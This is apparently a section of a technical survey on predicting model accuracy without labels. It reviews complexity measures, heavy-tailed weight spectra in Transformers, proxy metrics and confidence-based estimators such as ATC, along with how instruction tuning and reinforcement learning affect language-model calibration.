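Jiang and colleagues also tried to separate cause from correlation by calculating how much information a measure adds about which of two networks has the larger generalization gap when one or two hyperparameters are already known. On a scale from 0 to 1, magnitude-aware sharpness scored 0.054, about the same as the oracle with noise of 5 points (0.050). They called this controlled score only a small step towards establishing causes.

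### Where the 0.5 figure comes from

Štefánik cites this study for the claim that no unsupervised measure has, on average, a Spearman correlation above 0.5 with OOD accuracy, but the study doesn't support this. Jiang and colleagues calculated Kendall's tau, not Spearman's rho, and they correlated the measures with the generalisation gap on images from the same distribution. They tested neither OOD accuracy nor language models. Calling the measures "unsupervised" is also misleading, since sharpness and gradient noise require training labels.

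Some of the image results exceed 0.5. The highest tau on CIFAR-10 was 0.484, which would correspond to a Spearman correlation of about 0.67 for normally distributed data, and the highest Psi was 0.516. On SVHN, the magnitude-aware PAC-Bayes bound reached a tau of 0.639, only slightly higher than the 0.62 that ranking the networks by depth alone would give.

The correlation could therefore be higher or lower for language models on new domains, so the figure is neither a typical value nor an upper limit for them. A measure that ranked models perfectly by their gap on familiar data could still fail on a new domain, since models that do equally well on MNLI can differ on HANS. Evidence about language models has to come from tests on language models, such as those of heavy-tailed weight measures.

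### Average or worst case

A Psi of 0.516 means the measure orders about 76% of the controlled pairs correctly. The errors could be spread evenly across settings, or the measure could be reliable in most settings and always wrong in the rest. An average cannot distinguish these cases. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, argued that researchers should score measures by their worst case, because a satisfying theory of generalisation has to hold across all the settings it is meant to explain.

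They trained networks with every combination of five learning rates, five depths, five widths, four training set sizes and two datasets (CIFAR-10 and SVHN). They trained each of these 1,000 combinations ten times from different random starting points, then compared combinations that differed in one respect, such as a depth of two blocks against three. Each comparison has ten networks on either side, which gives 100 pairs. The sign-error, which is 0.5 for random guessing, is the share of pairs in which the measure wrongly predicts which network has the larger gap, with more weight on pairs whose gaps clearly differ.

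Each of the 24 measures had a maximum sign-error of 1, meaning that in at least one comparison it always predicted the wrong direction. This was true even of measures that did well on average.

The failures depended on what had changed:

- **Training-set size.** Most measures correctly fell as the training set grew. Some norms rose instead, mainly in shallow, narrow networks.
- **Depth.** Many measures failed in most comparisons. One PAC-Bayes measure worked well for a change from three blocks to four and failed completely for a change from four to five.
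- **Width.** Changing the width had so little effect that only 328 of 4,000 comparisons had a difference in gap larger than the noise from the test set. Every measure had a worst-case sign-error close to 1 on these.
- **Dataset.** No measure was robust across both datasets, but some were quite robust in 90% of the comparisons on SVHN alone.

Most measures in the earlier study by Jiang and colleagues did poorly on width, possibly because the study kept pairs of networks whose difference in gap was within the noise. Such pairs push any measure's score towards that of a coin flip.

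The two studies are also hard to compare for other reasons. Most of the networks in the first study used dropout, but none in the second did. The second study's 24 measures also left out gradient noise and worst-case sharpness, so its worst-case test did not include the measure with the best average in the first study. In both studies, path norms and PAC-Bayes measures did fairly well on average and spectral measures did poorly.

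Under worst-case scoring, one bad comparison among thousands is enough to fail a measure. This strict standard suits the search for a scientific explanation, which was the aim of Dziugaite and colleagues. A developer choosing between two classifiers might reasonably accept a measure that is right three times out of four. But without labelled data, the developer can't tell whether their choice is one where the measure always fails.

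Dziugaite and colleagues also tested whether the measures could predict the size of the gap. For each measure, they fitted a single straight line to predict the true gap across all 1,000 combinations. Many measures had a smaller worst-case error than a constant guess, so they contain some information that carries over between settings. Fitting the line required the true gaps, though, so using this method would require other networks with labelled test data.

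### The proof that tight bounds are "nowhere to be found"

Many complexity measures come from bounds on a network's error on fresh data, but most of these bounds are too loose to be informative for large networks. Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues asked whether better mathematics could fix this in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023). They call a bound uniformly tight if it is close to the true error for every training algorithm and every data distribution. They proved that no bound computed only from the training data and the trained network can be uniformly tight when the network is overparameterised, which roughly means it has far more parameters than training examples.

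A small example shows how the proof works. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely images with two possible labels, and a network flexible enough to fit any labelling of them. A developer trains it on 500 of the images, and it labels all 500 correctly. In one possible world, it also labels the other 500 correctly, so its error across all 1,000 is 0. In another, the labels of those other images are unrelated to the network's answers, so it gets about half of them wrong and its overall error is about 25%. The training data and the network are the same in both worlds, so any estimate based on them must be the same too, and in one world it will miss the true error by roughly 12.5 points or more. Garg and colleagues used the same kind of argument for new domains, but this example involves no shift between domains.

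A second theorem covers estimators that also know the training algorithm. Gastpar and colleagues proved that if an algorithm learns some kinds of task well enough, its error cannot be predictable across all distributions. In their example, there are eleven labels, and any two candidate rules agree on only one input in eleven. A trained model therefore has an error of 0 if it has learned the right rule and 10/11 if it has learned a wrong one. For a natural class of algorithms, no estimator can come within about 0.45 of the true error more than 60% of the time, while a coin flip between the two values would succeed 50% of the time.

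These theorems limit how tight a bound can be but not how well a measure ranks networks, so they are compatible with a tau of 0.484, or even 1, on a particular set of networks. They also cover all possible labellings, including random ones, while people who use sharpness care about real photographs and the usual training methods. A defender can therefore reply that a bound only needs to be tight in the cases that matter, and that one can check whether it is. Gastpar and colleagues accept that both positions are reasonable and that researchers disagree about which published bounds the theorems cover. They suggest that sharpness might still be a good estimator for networks trained in the standard way from random starting weights. They recommend that anyone who proposes a bound should state which data distributions or algorithms it is for.

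### Fragile measures

In the latest practical criticism, *Position* (Zhang and Louis, October 2025) argued that many measures are fragile, meaning that small changes in training can change a measure greatly while the network's accuracy barely changes.

Their main example is the path norm of ResNet-50, a widely used image network, on Fashion-MNIST, a set of pictures of clothing. With one common optimiser, the path norm started at about 100,000 and fell steadily as the training set grew. With Adam, another optimiser, it was near 0.1 and did not consistently rise or fall. With Adam's learning rate cut to a tenth, the path norm was again above 100,000 at first and fell by four orders of magnitude as the training set grew. The test error was similar in all three cases.

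The path norm also tracked the difficulty of the data inconsistently. When Zhang and Louis replaced a growing share of the training labels with wrong ones, which makes the test error rise, the path norm rose at some learning rates and fell at others.

A PAC-Bayes measure was less sensitive to the training settings, but its values were nearly the same for handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs, even though the network's error differed widely between them. This weakness matters more for estimating accuracy on new domains than the path norm's instability. Jiang and colleagues always compared networks within the same dataset, where a measure can rank them well without reflecting how hard the data is.

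In many modern networks, normalisation layers cancel the overall size of the weights, so doubling every weight leaves the output unchanged. Zhang and Louis also proved that training such a network with a constant learning rate gives exactly the same predictions at every step as training it with an exponentially growing learning rate and a suitably adjusted weight decay. The growing learning rate, however, makes the weights larger by an extra constant factor at each step, so their norm can become enormous without any change in accuracy. Dziugaite and colleagues had pointed out a simpler case, in which a valid bound on a linear classifier's error depends on the size of its weight vector even though its answers don't.

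Defenders of the measures argue that the choice of optimiser can affect how well a network generalises, so a useful measure should be sensitive to that choice. Zhang and Louis agree, but answer that a measure shouldn't change by orders of magnitude when the test error stays the same. Defenders also argue that the problem lies in crude versions of the measures, and that versions corrected for scale do better. Zhang and Louis say they tested such versions and still found reversals.

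The scale theorem is a weak objection to magnitude-aware sharpness, the best measure in the 2019 study. This measure allows each weight to change in proportion to its size, so multiplying all the weights by the same number leaves the measure essentially unchanged. Jiang and colleagues also merged the normalisation layers into the neighbouring weights before computing any measure, which cancels most rescaling of this kind.

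A measure can also be stable without being useful. Zhang and Louis scored each measure by how much it varied between networks with nearly the same test error. The number of weights got a perfect score, because training doesn't change it. But in the 2019 study, networks with more weights tended to have smaller gaps, the opposite of what a complexity measure should show.

As an alternative, Zhang and Louis recommend a bound based on the probability that a network with random weights would fit the training data. The bound followed the test error closely across datasets and training-set sizes, and it ranked the three datasets correctly by difficulty. It needs the labelled training data, and the researchers approximated it with a simpler statistical model of very wide networks. The bound also ignores how the network was trained, so it can't help a developer choose between two classifiers with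 the same architecture and training data, even if one used a much better learning rate.

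## Measures read from the weights of Transformers

Nearly all language models are Transformers, whose layers consist mostly of large weight matrices. Developers often publish a model's weights but not its training data, so outsiders cannot compute sharpness, gradient noise or any other measure that needs labelled training examples. Another family of measures uses only the eigenvalues of the weight matrices. Researchers can compute these measures without labels, but need labelled test data to check whether they predict accuracy.

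### From a weight matrix to an exponent

The best-known measure of this kind is the average power-law exponent. Computing it takes five steps:

1. Take one weight matrix W, with N rows and M columns (N at least as large as M), and multiply it by its own transpose to get the M × M matrix WᵀW.
2. Find the M eigenvalues of WᵀW. Each is the square of a factor by which W stretches its input in some direction.
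3. Choose a threshold and keep only the eigenvalues above it, which form the tail.
4. Fit a power law to the tail, so that the density of eigenvalues near a value x is proportional to x^(-α).
5. Repeat this for every layer and average the exponents α.

Doubling x divides the density by 4 when the exponent is 2, and by 16 when it is 4. A small exponent therefore means a heavy tail, in which some eigenvalues are far larger than the rest.

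For k eigenvalues above a threshold t, the standard estimate of the exponent is α = 1 + k / Σ ln(λᵢ/t). With a threshold of 1, a tail of 2, 4 and 8 gives an exponent of about 1.7, and a tail of 1.2, 1.5 and 2 gives about 3.3. Real matrices have hundreds or thousands of eigenvalues, but the calculation is the same. Unlike norms, the exponent doesn't depend on the arbitrary scale of the weights, because doubling every weight multiplies both the eigenvalues and the threshold by four and leaves their ratios unchanged.

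The theory of heavy-tailed self-regularisation gives a reason to expect a smaller exponent in a better model. Before training, the weights are random and the eigenvalues stay within a limited range. Training builds correlations from the data into the weights, which pushes some eigenvalues far above the others. Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2021), in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, argue that a small exponent indicates that a model has captured correlations at many scales, such as between neighbouring words and between distant parts of a sentence. They acknowledge that "scale" is poorly defined for text and that several mechanisms could produce the power laws. The link to accuracy is therefore a conjecture borrowed from physics, and support for it depends on the correlations researchers find between the exponent and accuracy.

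In *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Prasad and colleagues (2026) observed part of this process. The exponents started out large and uniform, fell during training, and kept roughly the same pattern across layers after step 16,000. They describe layers with larger exponents as "over-trained", while the 2021 paper treats large exponents as a sign of too little training.

### Where the fit goes wrong

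Eigenvalues can appear to follow a power law when they don't, because lognormal and exponential distributions look similar to one over a limited range. Yang and colleagues measured fit by the largest distance between the fitted and actual cumulative distributions. In their three examples, a matrix with an exponent of 1.76 had a distance of 0.05, one with 3.46 had 0.07, and one with 4.84 had 0.11. The last two had no clear power-law section. Yang and colleagues advise against using the exponent in such cases, which typically occur when it is above 4. A threshold that includes less of the tail can also make a poor fit look good.

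They also tried an exponential curve, e^(-λx), and a truncated power law, x^(-β)e^(-λx). The truncated power law reduced the three distances to 0.02, 0.02 and 0.06. A smaller λ means a heavier tail, so it should also indicate a better model. The distance can also serve as a measure, on the theory that the eigenvalues of a well-trained model follow the curve more closely. All of these are "shape" measures, whereas norms measure the size of the weights.

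Martin and colleagues had already found that combining shape and size in one measure could mislead. They collected published models whose accuracy others had measured on labelled benchmarks. Their main measure multiplies each matrix's exponent by the logarithm of its largest eigenvalue. Among 19 ResNet image networks, this weighted exponent had an absolute Kendall's tau of 0.89 with accuracy, compared with 0.79 for two norms.

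This measure failed on the original GPT, which had the same architecture as GPT2-small but was trained on a deficient data set. It ranked GPT first with a score of 7.01, ahead of the four GPT2 models, which scored between 7.17 and 9.74, although GPT was the worst of the five. The two norms and a fourth measure also ranked GPT first. The plain average exponent correctly ranked GPT below GPT2-small, but Martin and colleagues found it less useful for ordering well-trained models. A developer would therefore need to know whether a model was well trained before choosing which measure to use.

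### 360 translation models

Yang and colleagues ran the first systematic test of these measures on language tasks. They trained 360 Transformers to translate German into English, varying the number of training sentences (160,000 to 2.56 million), the learning rate, the width and the depth. They scored each model by BLEU, which counts the short word sequences that a translation shares with a human reference. The reference translations of the test sentences were the labels for checking the measures.

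Yang, Theisen and colleagues compared 28 measures in three ways. First, they followed each of the 360 models through training and calculated the Spearman correlation between each measure and the test BLEU score. Second, they compared models that differed in only one setting. Third, they used 51 published models, including BERT, GPT2 and T5. They mostly present the correlations as box plots, so the order of the measures is clearer than the exact values. The rankings in the table follow the plots in the 2023 conference version, *Test Accuracy vs. Generalization Gap*.

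| Type of measure | During training: places among 28 | One setting varied | Published models: places among 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 10 | Mostly right; several close to 1 for training-set size | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 7 |
| Mixed shape and size | 6, 7, 11, 12 | Varied | 3, 8, 9, 12 |
| Norms | 14, 15, 18, 20, 27, 28 | Followed the gap better than BLEU | 10, 11 |
| Margin | 4, 9, 23 to 26 | Followed the gap better than BLEU | Not tested |
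| PAC-Bayes | 13, 16, 17, 19, 21, 22 | Followed the gap better than BLEU | Not tested |

Margin measures depend on how far the model scores the correct word above the highest-scoring wrong word. Both margin and PAC-Bayes measures need training data, so Yang and colleagues could not compute them for the published models. The simplest margin measure ranked fourth during training, but this only weakly supports the theory behind it, because the theory requires a positive margin and the translation models' margin stayed negative throughout.

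If a model's BLEU score rises steadily during training, any measure that also changes steadily will correlate almost perfectly with it, even one that only tracks the number of passes through the data. The λ of the truncated power law did more than track training time, since it also followed the BLEU score in models trained without dropout, which began to overfit.

The results for training-set size have a similar weakness. More sentences gave better translations, so a measure that reflected only the number of sentences would also have a correlation close to 1. The correlations for norms improved greatly when the researchers divided the norms by the square root of that number. In the technical report's results for models trained on Wikipedia text, Reddit posts and MNLI, the average exponent was also lower for the better models, but these models again differed in the amount of training data.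 The learning-rate results, where shape measures did particularly well, are more useful to a developer because there is no simple rule for which of eight learning rates is best.

No measure had a particularly strong correlation for the published models. The test also assumed that the larger model in each family was the better one, so it measured how well the eigenvalues indicated a model's size, which is usually public. The best measure during training, the λ of the exponential curve, ranked sixth for the published models. The best measure for the published models was the distance from a plain power law, which had ranked tenth during training.

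### Ranking the gap does not rank the error

The 28 measures rank in nearly the opposite order when they are judged by how well they track the generalisation gap instead of the test BLEU score. The exponential λ tracked BLEU best and the gap worst. The two plain norms that ranked last for BLEU ranked third and fourth for the gap.

Yang and colleagues point out that even a developer who knows the training errors can't always turn a perfect ranking of the gap into a ranking of test error. Suppose model A has a training error of 10%, model B has a training error of 20%, and a perfect measure says that A has the larger gap:

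| | Gap of A | Gap of B | Test error of A | Test error of B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 15 points | 12 points | 25% | 32% | A |
| Case 2 | 25 points | 12 points | 35% | 32% | B |

Both cases have the same training errors and the same ranking of the gaps, but a different model is better in each. This problem was small in the image study by Jiang and colleagues because their networks fitted nearly all of their training data. Language models seldom fit their training data so closely.

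The norms ranked the translation models in nearly the reverse order of their performance, but Yang and colleagues note that the direction of this correlation isn't stable. In earlier image studies, it was often the opposite. Without labels, a developer therefore can't tell whether to reverse the ranking for the models at hand.

### Simpson's paradox

A measure can also order models correctly within each family and wrongly across families, an example of what statisticians call Simpson's paradox. Take four invented models:

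| Model | Exponent | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Family A, large | 2.2 | 24 |
| Family A, small | 2.6 | 20 |
| Family B, large | 3.2 | 34 |
| Family B, small | 3.6 | 30 |

Within each family, the model with the smaller exponent scores higher. But both models in family B have larger exponents and higher scores than both models in family A. The exponent therefore orders two of the six pairs correctly and four wrongly, which gives a Kendall's tau of -0.33.

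Yang and colleagues saw this reversal when they added translation models trained with very large learning rates. The shape measures still trended in the right direction within groups of similar models, but the trend across all the models was reversed. A related failure appeared among 24 small versions of BERT with four widths and six depths. The λ of the truncated power law correctly ranked wider models higher, but it also ranked shallower models higher, although they perform worse. The distance from the same curve gave the correct trend for both width and depth.

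Defenders of the theory say that it applies to well-trained models and that poorly trained ones should be left out. This is reasonable when testing the theory, but hard to do with unfamiliar models, because the measure is meant to show how well they were trained. Martin and colleagues also advise caution when comparing very different architectures. In their image networks, the exponents stayed near 2 through most layers of a deep ResNet but reached about 8 in some layers of a DenseNet. Developers choosing between published models often compare different families, where the measures are least reliable.

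### One score for every domain

A measure of the weights gives the Houston classifier the same score for every city, so it can't be used to estimate how far accuracy falls in any of them.

A measure computed only from weights also cannot rank models correctly on every domain unless the models' order by accuracy is the same on all of them. Suppose one classifier scores 80% in Memphis and 60% in New York, while another scores 75% and 70%. The first is better in Memphis and the second in New York, but the measure ranks them the same way for both cities, so it must be wrong for one of them. Yang and colleagues did not test their measures on new domains, so their correlations are not direct evidence about how well the measures predict OOD accuracy.

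### Spectral signatures

Zhang and colleagues keep the exponent of every matrix instead of averaging the exponents, which gives seven numbers per layer, or 224 for a model with 32 layers. They call these numbers a spectral signature and do not assume that smaller exponents are better. They treat two models as similar if their exponents rise and fall in the same way from layer to layer.

Comparing signatures matched 128 fine-tuned models to the right one of eight base models 98% of the time. This works because fine-tuning hardly changes the exponents. For example, Llama-3.1 and Tulu-3, which was made by training Llama-3.1 further, both have values of about 2.85. This stability is a drawback for estimating accuracy, because two classifiers fine-tuned from the same base could have almost identical signatures but very different accuracy on tweets from Memphis.

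To predict a model's benchmark score, Zhang and colleagues find the three models with the most similar signatures and average their known scores, giving closer models more weight. For example, if the three models are at distances of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04 and scored 46, 48 and 60, the predicted score is 48.6. They tested this on 499 models from a public leaderboard, using the known scores of about half to predict the scores of the rest.

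| Benchmark | MAE from signatures, in points | MAE from hidden states (EmbedLLM), in points |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.95 | 3.14 |
| ARC | 2.27 | 1.61 |
| TruthfulQA | 2.99 | 1.96 |
| HellaSwag | 3.25 | 3.50 |

These errors are small. For a model with 50% accuracy, testing it on about 420 random labelled questions would give the same MAE of 1.95 points. But, as in *Operadic consistency*, the known scores come from the same benchmark as the prediction, so someone must already have scored about 250 other models on the target questions.

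The low error may also come largely from similarities between related models. A leaderboard contains many models fine-tuned from the same base, and a random split puts some of them in the training set and others in the test set. Neither of the two methods that Zhang and colleagues used for comparison simply averages the scores of related models, so it is unclear how much the signature improves on knowing the base model. Within two families, they also examined fine-tuned models that had gained more than 5 points over their base. The predictions had a statistically significant rank correlation with the true scores in seven of eight cases, which suggests that the signature carries some information beyond which base a model came from.

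In the main test, the rank correlation was significant in all 100 random splits, but with 250 models a tau of about 0.08 is enough to be significant. Zhang and colleagues present the signature as a proxy for "broad performance trends" and do not claim that it can estimate accuracy on a domain where nobody has scored any models.

### Reading expert solutions

A ranking for a particular target requires some information about that target. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, get this information from worked solutions. They give a model each problem together with an expert's solution and record, at every token (a word or part of a word), how much probability the model assigned to the expert's next token. The model doesn't have to solve the problem, so a weak model that never reaches the right answer may still assign more probability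 to the expert's steps than an even weaker model does.

The method computes ten statistics from these probabilities, such as how often the expert's token is among the model's five most probable tokens. It averages each statistic in eight ways, for example with more weight on rare tokens, which gives 80 measures. A linear ranker is then trained to combine them, using pairs of models whose order on other benchmarks is known.

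The test covered 18 models and six hard benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming. The ranker learned from four benchmarks at a time and ranked the models on the other two. Its mean Spearman correlation with true accuracy was 0.81, against 0.36 for the models' loss on general web text. For normally distributed data, these correlations correspond to ordering about 81% and 62% of model pairs correctly. Like a weight measure, loss on web text gives each model one score for all targets. But using information about the target was not enough by itself, because an earlier method that also uses expert solutions reached only 0.33. The best single measure chosen on the four known benchmarks reached 0.54. Most of the improvement came from learning how to combine measures, which requires labels from those benchmarks.

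The method also needs worked solutions. Humans could write them, but in this test three strong open-weight models did, and the researchers kept both right and wrong solutions. The method can therefore work without verified answers if a strong enough model is available. It is unknown how quickly the ranking gets worse when weaker models write the solutions. A developer who has good solutions could often use them to grade the final answers of the models being ranked, so the method is most useful where running or grading those models is expensive, or where they all score close to zero.

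Patel and colleagues' main comparison also omits a simple baseline that ranks the models by their average accuracy on the four known benchmarks. Models that are good at one kind of hard reasoning are often good at another, so this baseline might do well without any expert solutions, at least for models that already have scores.

The ranker produces only an order. To forecast accuracy, Patel and colleagues followed one model, OLMo-3-7B, through training. For each of ten benchmarks, they fitted a curve relating one of their measures to the model's accuracy up to step 80,000, then used it to predict accuracy at step 1.4 million. The average error was 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for a curve based on loss. Fitting each curve required labelled answers from the same benchmark.

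## Tests of confidence-based estimates

Unlike a measure of the weights, the Houston classifier's output probabilities vary from tweet to tweet, so they can give each city its own estimate. The classifier's confidence on a tweet is the probability of the answer it chooses. Three estimates of target accuracy use this number:

- Average confidence = mean confidence on the target inputs
- Difference of confidences (DOC) = source accuracy - (mean source confidence - mean target confidence)
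- ATC = share of target inputs with confidence above the threshold set on source data

Average confidence needs no labels, but DOC and ATC need labelled source data that the model did not train on, since a model usually does better on its own training data. ATC also works with other scores, such as the entropy of the probabilities. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro applied ATC to summaries of entropy over a language model's whole answer.

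Suppose the classifier is right on 80% of held-out Houston tweets, with a mean confidence of 90%. ATC sets the threshold so that 20% of these tweets fall below it, to match the 20% that the classifier gets wrong. On Memphis tweets, the mean confidence is 82%, and 35% of the tweets fall below the threshold. Average confidence predicts an accuracy of 82%, DOC predicts 80 - (90 - 82) = 72%, and ATC predicts 65%. Finding out which estimate is closest requires labels from Memphis.

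Average confidence, DOC and ATC all fail when the classifier is confidently wrong. Suppose 30% of tweets in both Houston and New York contain a word that is an insult in Houston but friendly in New York. The classifier labels all of these tweets offensive with 97% confidence, which is always right in Houston and always wrong in New York. If the other tweets are alike in both cities, 20% of New York tweets fall below ATC's threshold, as in Houston, so ATC still predicts 80% accuracy when the true accuracy is 50%. Average confidence and DOC also give the same estimates for both cities, because the confidences are the same. This is a practical example of the impossibility result of Garg and colleagues.

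Confidence-based estimates can also fail outside text. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) warns that radar detectors may assign high confidence to wrong classes when the echoes differ from the training data. Average confidence then overestimates accuracy, and ATC can also be badly biased.

### Temperature scaling

Neural networks are often overconfident even on source data. The usual correction is temperature scaling, which divides the logits (the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities) by a single number T:

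probability of answer j = exp(zⱼ/T) / Σₖ exp(zₖ/T)

With logits of 3 and 0, the confidence is 95% at T = 1 and 82% at T = 2. The developer chooses the T whose probabilities best fit the labelled source data. The model's answers and accuracy stay the same, because dividing every logit by the same number doesn't change their order. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) states that temperature can only flatten or sharpen a model's existing probabilities.

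Temperature scaling has no effect on ATC when there are only two possible answers, because it doesn't change how inputs rank by confidence. With three or more answers, it can change the ranking. For example, at T = 1, an input with logits of 2, 0 and 0 has a confidence of 79%, and an input with logits of 4, 3 and -10 has a confidence of 73%. At T = 2, their confidences are 58% and 62%, so the order reverses.

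*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) notes that calibration commonly gets worse under distribution shift. One reason is that calibration averages over different inputs with the same confidence. Suppose the corrected Houston classifier has 80% confidence on both jokes and political tweets, which are equally common there. It is right on 95% of the political tweets and 65% of the jokes, so its average accuracy matches its confidence. In a city where all of these tweets are jokes, 80% is 15 points too high, even though the classifier is as accurate on jokes as before. No single T can fix this for both cities, because the right confidence depends on the mix of tweets. Reweighting the source data could fix it if covariate shift and overlap hold.

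### The 2022 experiments

Garg and colleagues tested these estimates mostly on images. They used convolutional networks on photographs with added noise or blur, newly collected photographs, sketches, satellite images and microscope images of cells. In some tests, the target images showed new subtypes of the source classes, such as dog breeds that were missing from the source. For text, they fine-tuned DistilBERT on two datasets. In the first, the model predicts the star rating of Amazon reviews, and the target domain contains new reviewers. In the second, CivilComments, the model predicts whether an online comment is toxic, and the target sets depend on whether comments mention particular groups, such as women or Muslims.

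The table gives the mean absolute error in percentage points after temperature scaling on source data.

| Target domain | Average confidence | DOC | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted images | 11.9 | 11.1 | 4.3 |
| ImageNet, new photographs and sketches | 6.0 | 5.8 | 2.2 |
| ImageNet, corrupted images | 8.5 | 7.9 | 2.5 |
| ENTITY-13, same subtypes | 10.9 | 10.5 | 3.9 |
| ENTITY-13, new subtypes | 21.6 | 21.2 | 10.3 |
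| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| CivilComments | 11.0 | 11.0 | 7.1 |

Garg and colleagues' claim that ATC is two to four times more accurate than earlier methods holds mainly for images. On text, its error was only about a third smaller than that of the best alternative, which was DOC for Amazon reviews and importance reweighting for CivilComments. Its 7.1-point error on CivilComments is also large, since labelling 32 random comments would give an estimate at least as accurate. The text tests used one small model and two datasets, so they are weak evidence about language models.

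Temperature scaling cut the error of average confidence from 18.1 to 6.0 points on the new ImageNet photographs and sketches and from 8.0 to 2.4 on Amazon reviews. The reduction was proportionally smaller on CivilComments, where the error fell from 16.8 to 11.0.

New subtypes were the hardest case for every method. Garg and colleagues also tried to correct DOC by fitting a line to labelled target sets with familiar subtypes. On Living-17, a dataset of living things, this cut DOC's error on new subtypes from 24.4 to 13.3 points, but ATC's error was 10.2 points without any fitting. The relation between DOC and accuracy changed with the subtypes, so labels from one kind of shift only partly corrected the estimates for another.

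ATC is still used. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) calls it "heuristic yet effective" and proposes a separate threshold for each class. This could help with a classifier that is right on 90% of the tweets it calls inoffensive but only 60% of those it calls offensive, since a single threshold does not account for this difference. Setting the thresholds requires labeled source examples from every class.

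### A case in which ATC is exact

Garg and colleagues use a toy model to explain why ATC can work even when the classifier is badly calibrated. In this model, every input is either positive or negative and has two features. The core feature is equally likely to take any value between 1 and 5 for positive inputs, and any value between -5 and -1 for negative ones, so its sign always matches the correct answer. The other feature is a shortcut, or "spurious" feature, which is either +1 or -1. Its sign matches the correct answer for only 80% of source inputs.

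The classifier adds 5 times the core feature to 10 times the shortcut and answers "positive" if the total is above zero. Its confidence rises with the total's distance from zero. When the shortcut has the right sign, the classifier is always right and very confident. When the shortcut has the wrong sign, the classifier is wrong if the core feature is between 1 and 2 in size, which is true of a quarter of these inputs. The shortcut has the wrong sign on 20% of source inputs, so the source error is 20% × 1/4 = 5%.

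ATC sets its threshold so that 5% of source inputs fall below it. These are the inputs whose total is within 2.5 of zero, which corresponds to a confidence below about 92%. Only inputs with a misleading shortcut come this close to zero, and a quarter of them do. If the shortcut misleads on 60% of target inputs, the true error is 60% × 1/4 = 15%. The same share of target inputs falls below the threshold, so ATC's estimate of 85% accuracy is exact. Average confidence gives an estimate of 95.9%, and DOC gives 92.2%.

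ATC works because the shift changes how often the shortcut points to the wrong label but nothing else about the inputs. Garg and colleagues proved that, for this kind of shift, the error in ATC's accuracy estimate shrinks towards zero as the source sample grows, if the classifier gives the core feature a positive weight.

ATC can fail if the core feature changes too. Suppose the core feature's size is always between 1 and 2 in the target domain. The classifier is then wrong on every input with a misleading shortcut, but only half of these inputs fall below the threshold, so ATC predicts 70% accuracy when the true figure is 40%. The radar paper states that average confidence and ATC require covariate shift. This example meets that condition, because the core feature still determines the answer and every target input could have occurred in the source domain, so covariate shift isn't enough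 to make ATC accurate.

### How later training changes a language model's confidence

On multiple-choice questions, a language model's confidence can be the probability of a single token, such as "B". Confidence is harder to measure on open questions because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer in different words. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, therefore sampled 50 responses to each question and grouped them by meaning. If 35 of the 50 mean Paris, the model's answer is Paris and its confidence is 70%, which can be computed without labels.

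One study ran more than 650 evaluations on mathematics and factual questions, with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, were nearly always well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Even models with a billion parameters or fewer did well. Models with further training to follow instructions were often overconfident. In a comparison of three versions of Mistral-7B, the base model and a version trained on example answers were better calibrated than a version trained to prefer some answers over others, which suggests that the type of training matters.

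Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation starts from the loss that base models minimise, which penalises wrong probabilities. If a model were 70% confident on questions that it gets right 60% of the time, it could lower its loss by moving some probability from its most likely answer to others. They proved that a model is calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. They conjecture that pretraining finds these adjustments if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer, and their experiments support this. The argument does not apply to training on preferences or rewards, which minimises a different loss.

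The argument covers questions that resemble the pretraining data, so it gives little assurance about a domain new to the model. But it suggests a check that needs no labels. Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-ons to predict the distribution of a model's answers from the question alone. On school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5 base models whose answers were easier to predict were also better calibrated. A developer could run the same test on target questions, although how well it works on other kinds of question is unknown.

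*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) measured the effect of instruction tuning on six open models. It used expected calibration error (ECE), which groups answers by confidence and averages the distance between confidence and accuracy across the groups. On MMLU, instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 points and ECE by 13.1 points. Adding the chat template, which marks the user's and the assistant's turns, raised ECE by another 2.7 points. Tuning and the template together raised ECE from 0.06 to 0.11 for the larger Llama 3.1, but from 0.06 to 0.42 for the smallest Gemma 3.

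These figures don't show how far average confidence would miss accuracy, because they cover all four options for each question, including the ones the model didn't choose. A general rise in confidence wouldn't necessarily harm ATC, which uses only how inputs rank by confidence. It would harm ATC if tuning made right and wrong answers harder to tell apart.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that the models were more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's. When they asked the models for the probability that an answer was true, the average difference was 16 points. Presenting the answer as the user's, which requires no labels, reduced ECE by 10 to 26 points on average, depending on how they asked for confidence.

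### Reinforcement learning and long reasoning

Developers also train many recent models by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B this way and tested it on competition mathematics. Its mean confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its calibration error, counting only groups of answers where confidence exceeded accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

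The reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct, so the model gains nothing by keeping some probability on alternatives. Ma and colleagues state that the best strategy puts all probability on one correct response. Spreading it over several correct responses would earn the same reward, so training allows this concentration but doesn't require it. They also argue that a model may be overconfident on new domains because its probabilities change gradually as the question changes, while the correct answer can change abruptly. A model that is almost certain on its training problems will therefore be almost certain on similar problems, even those it gets wrong.

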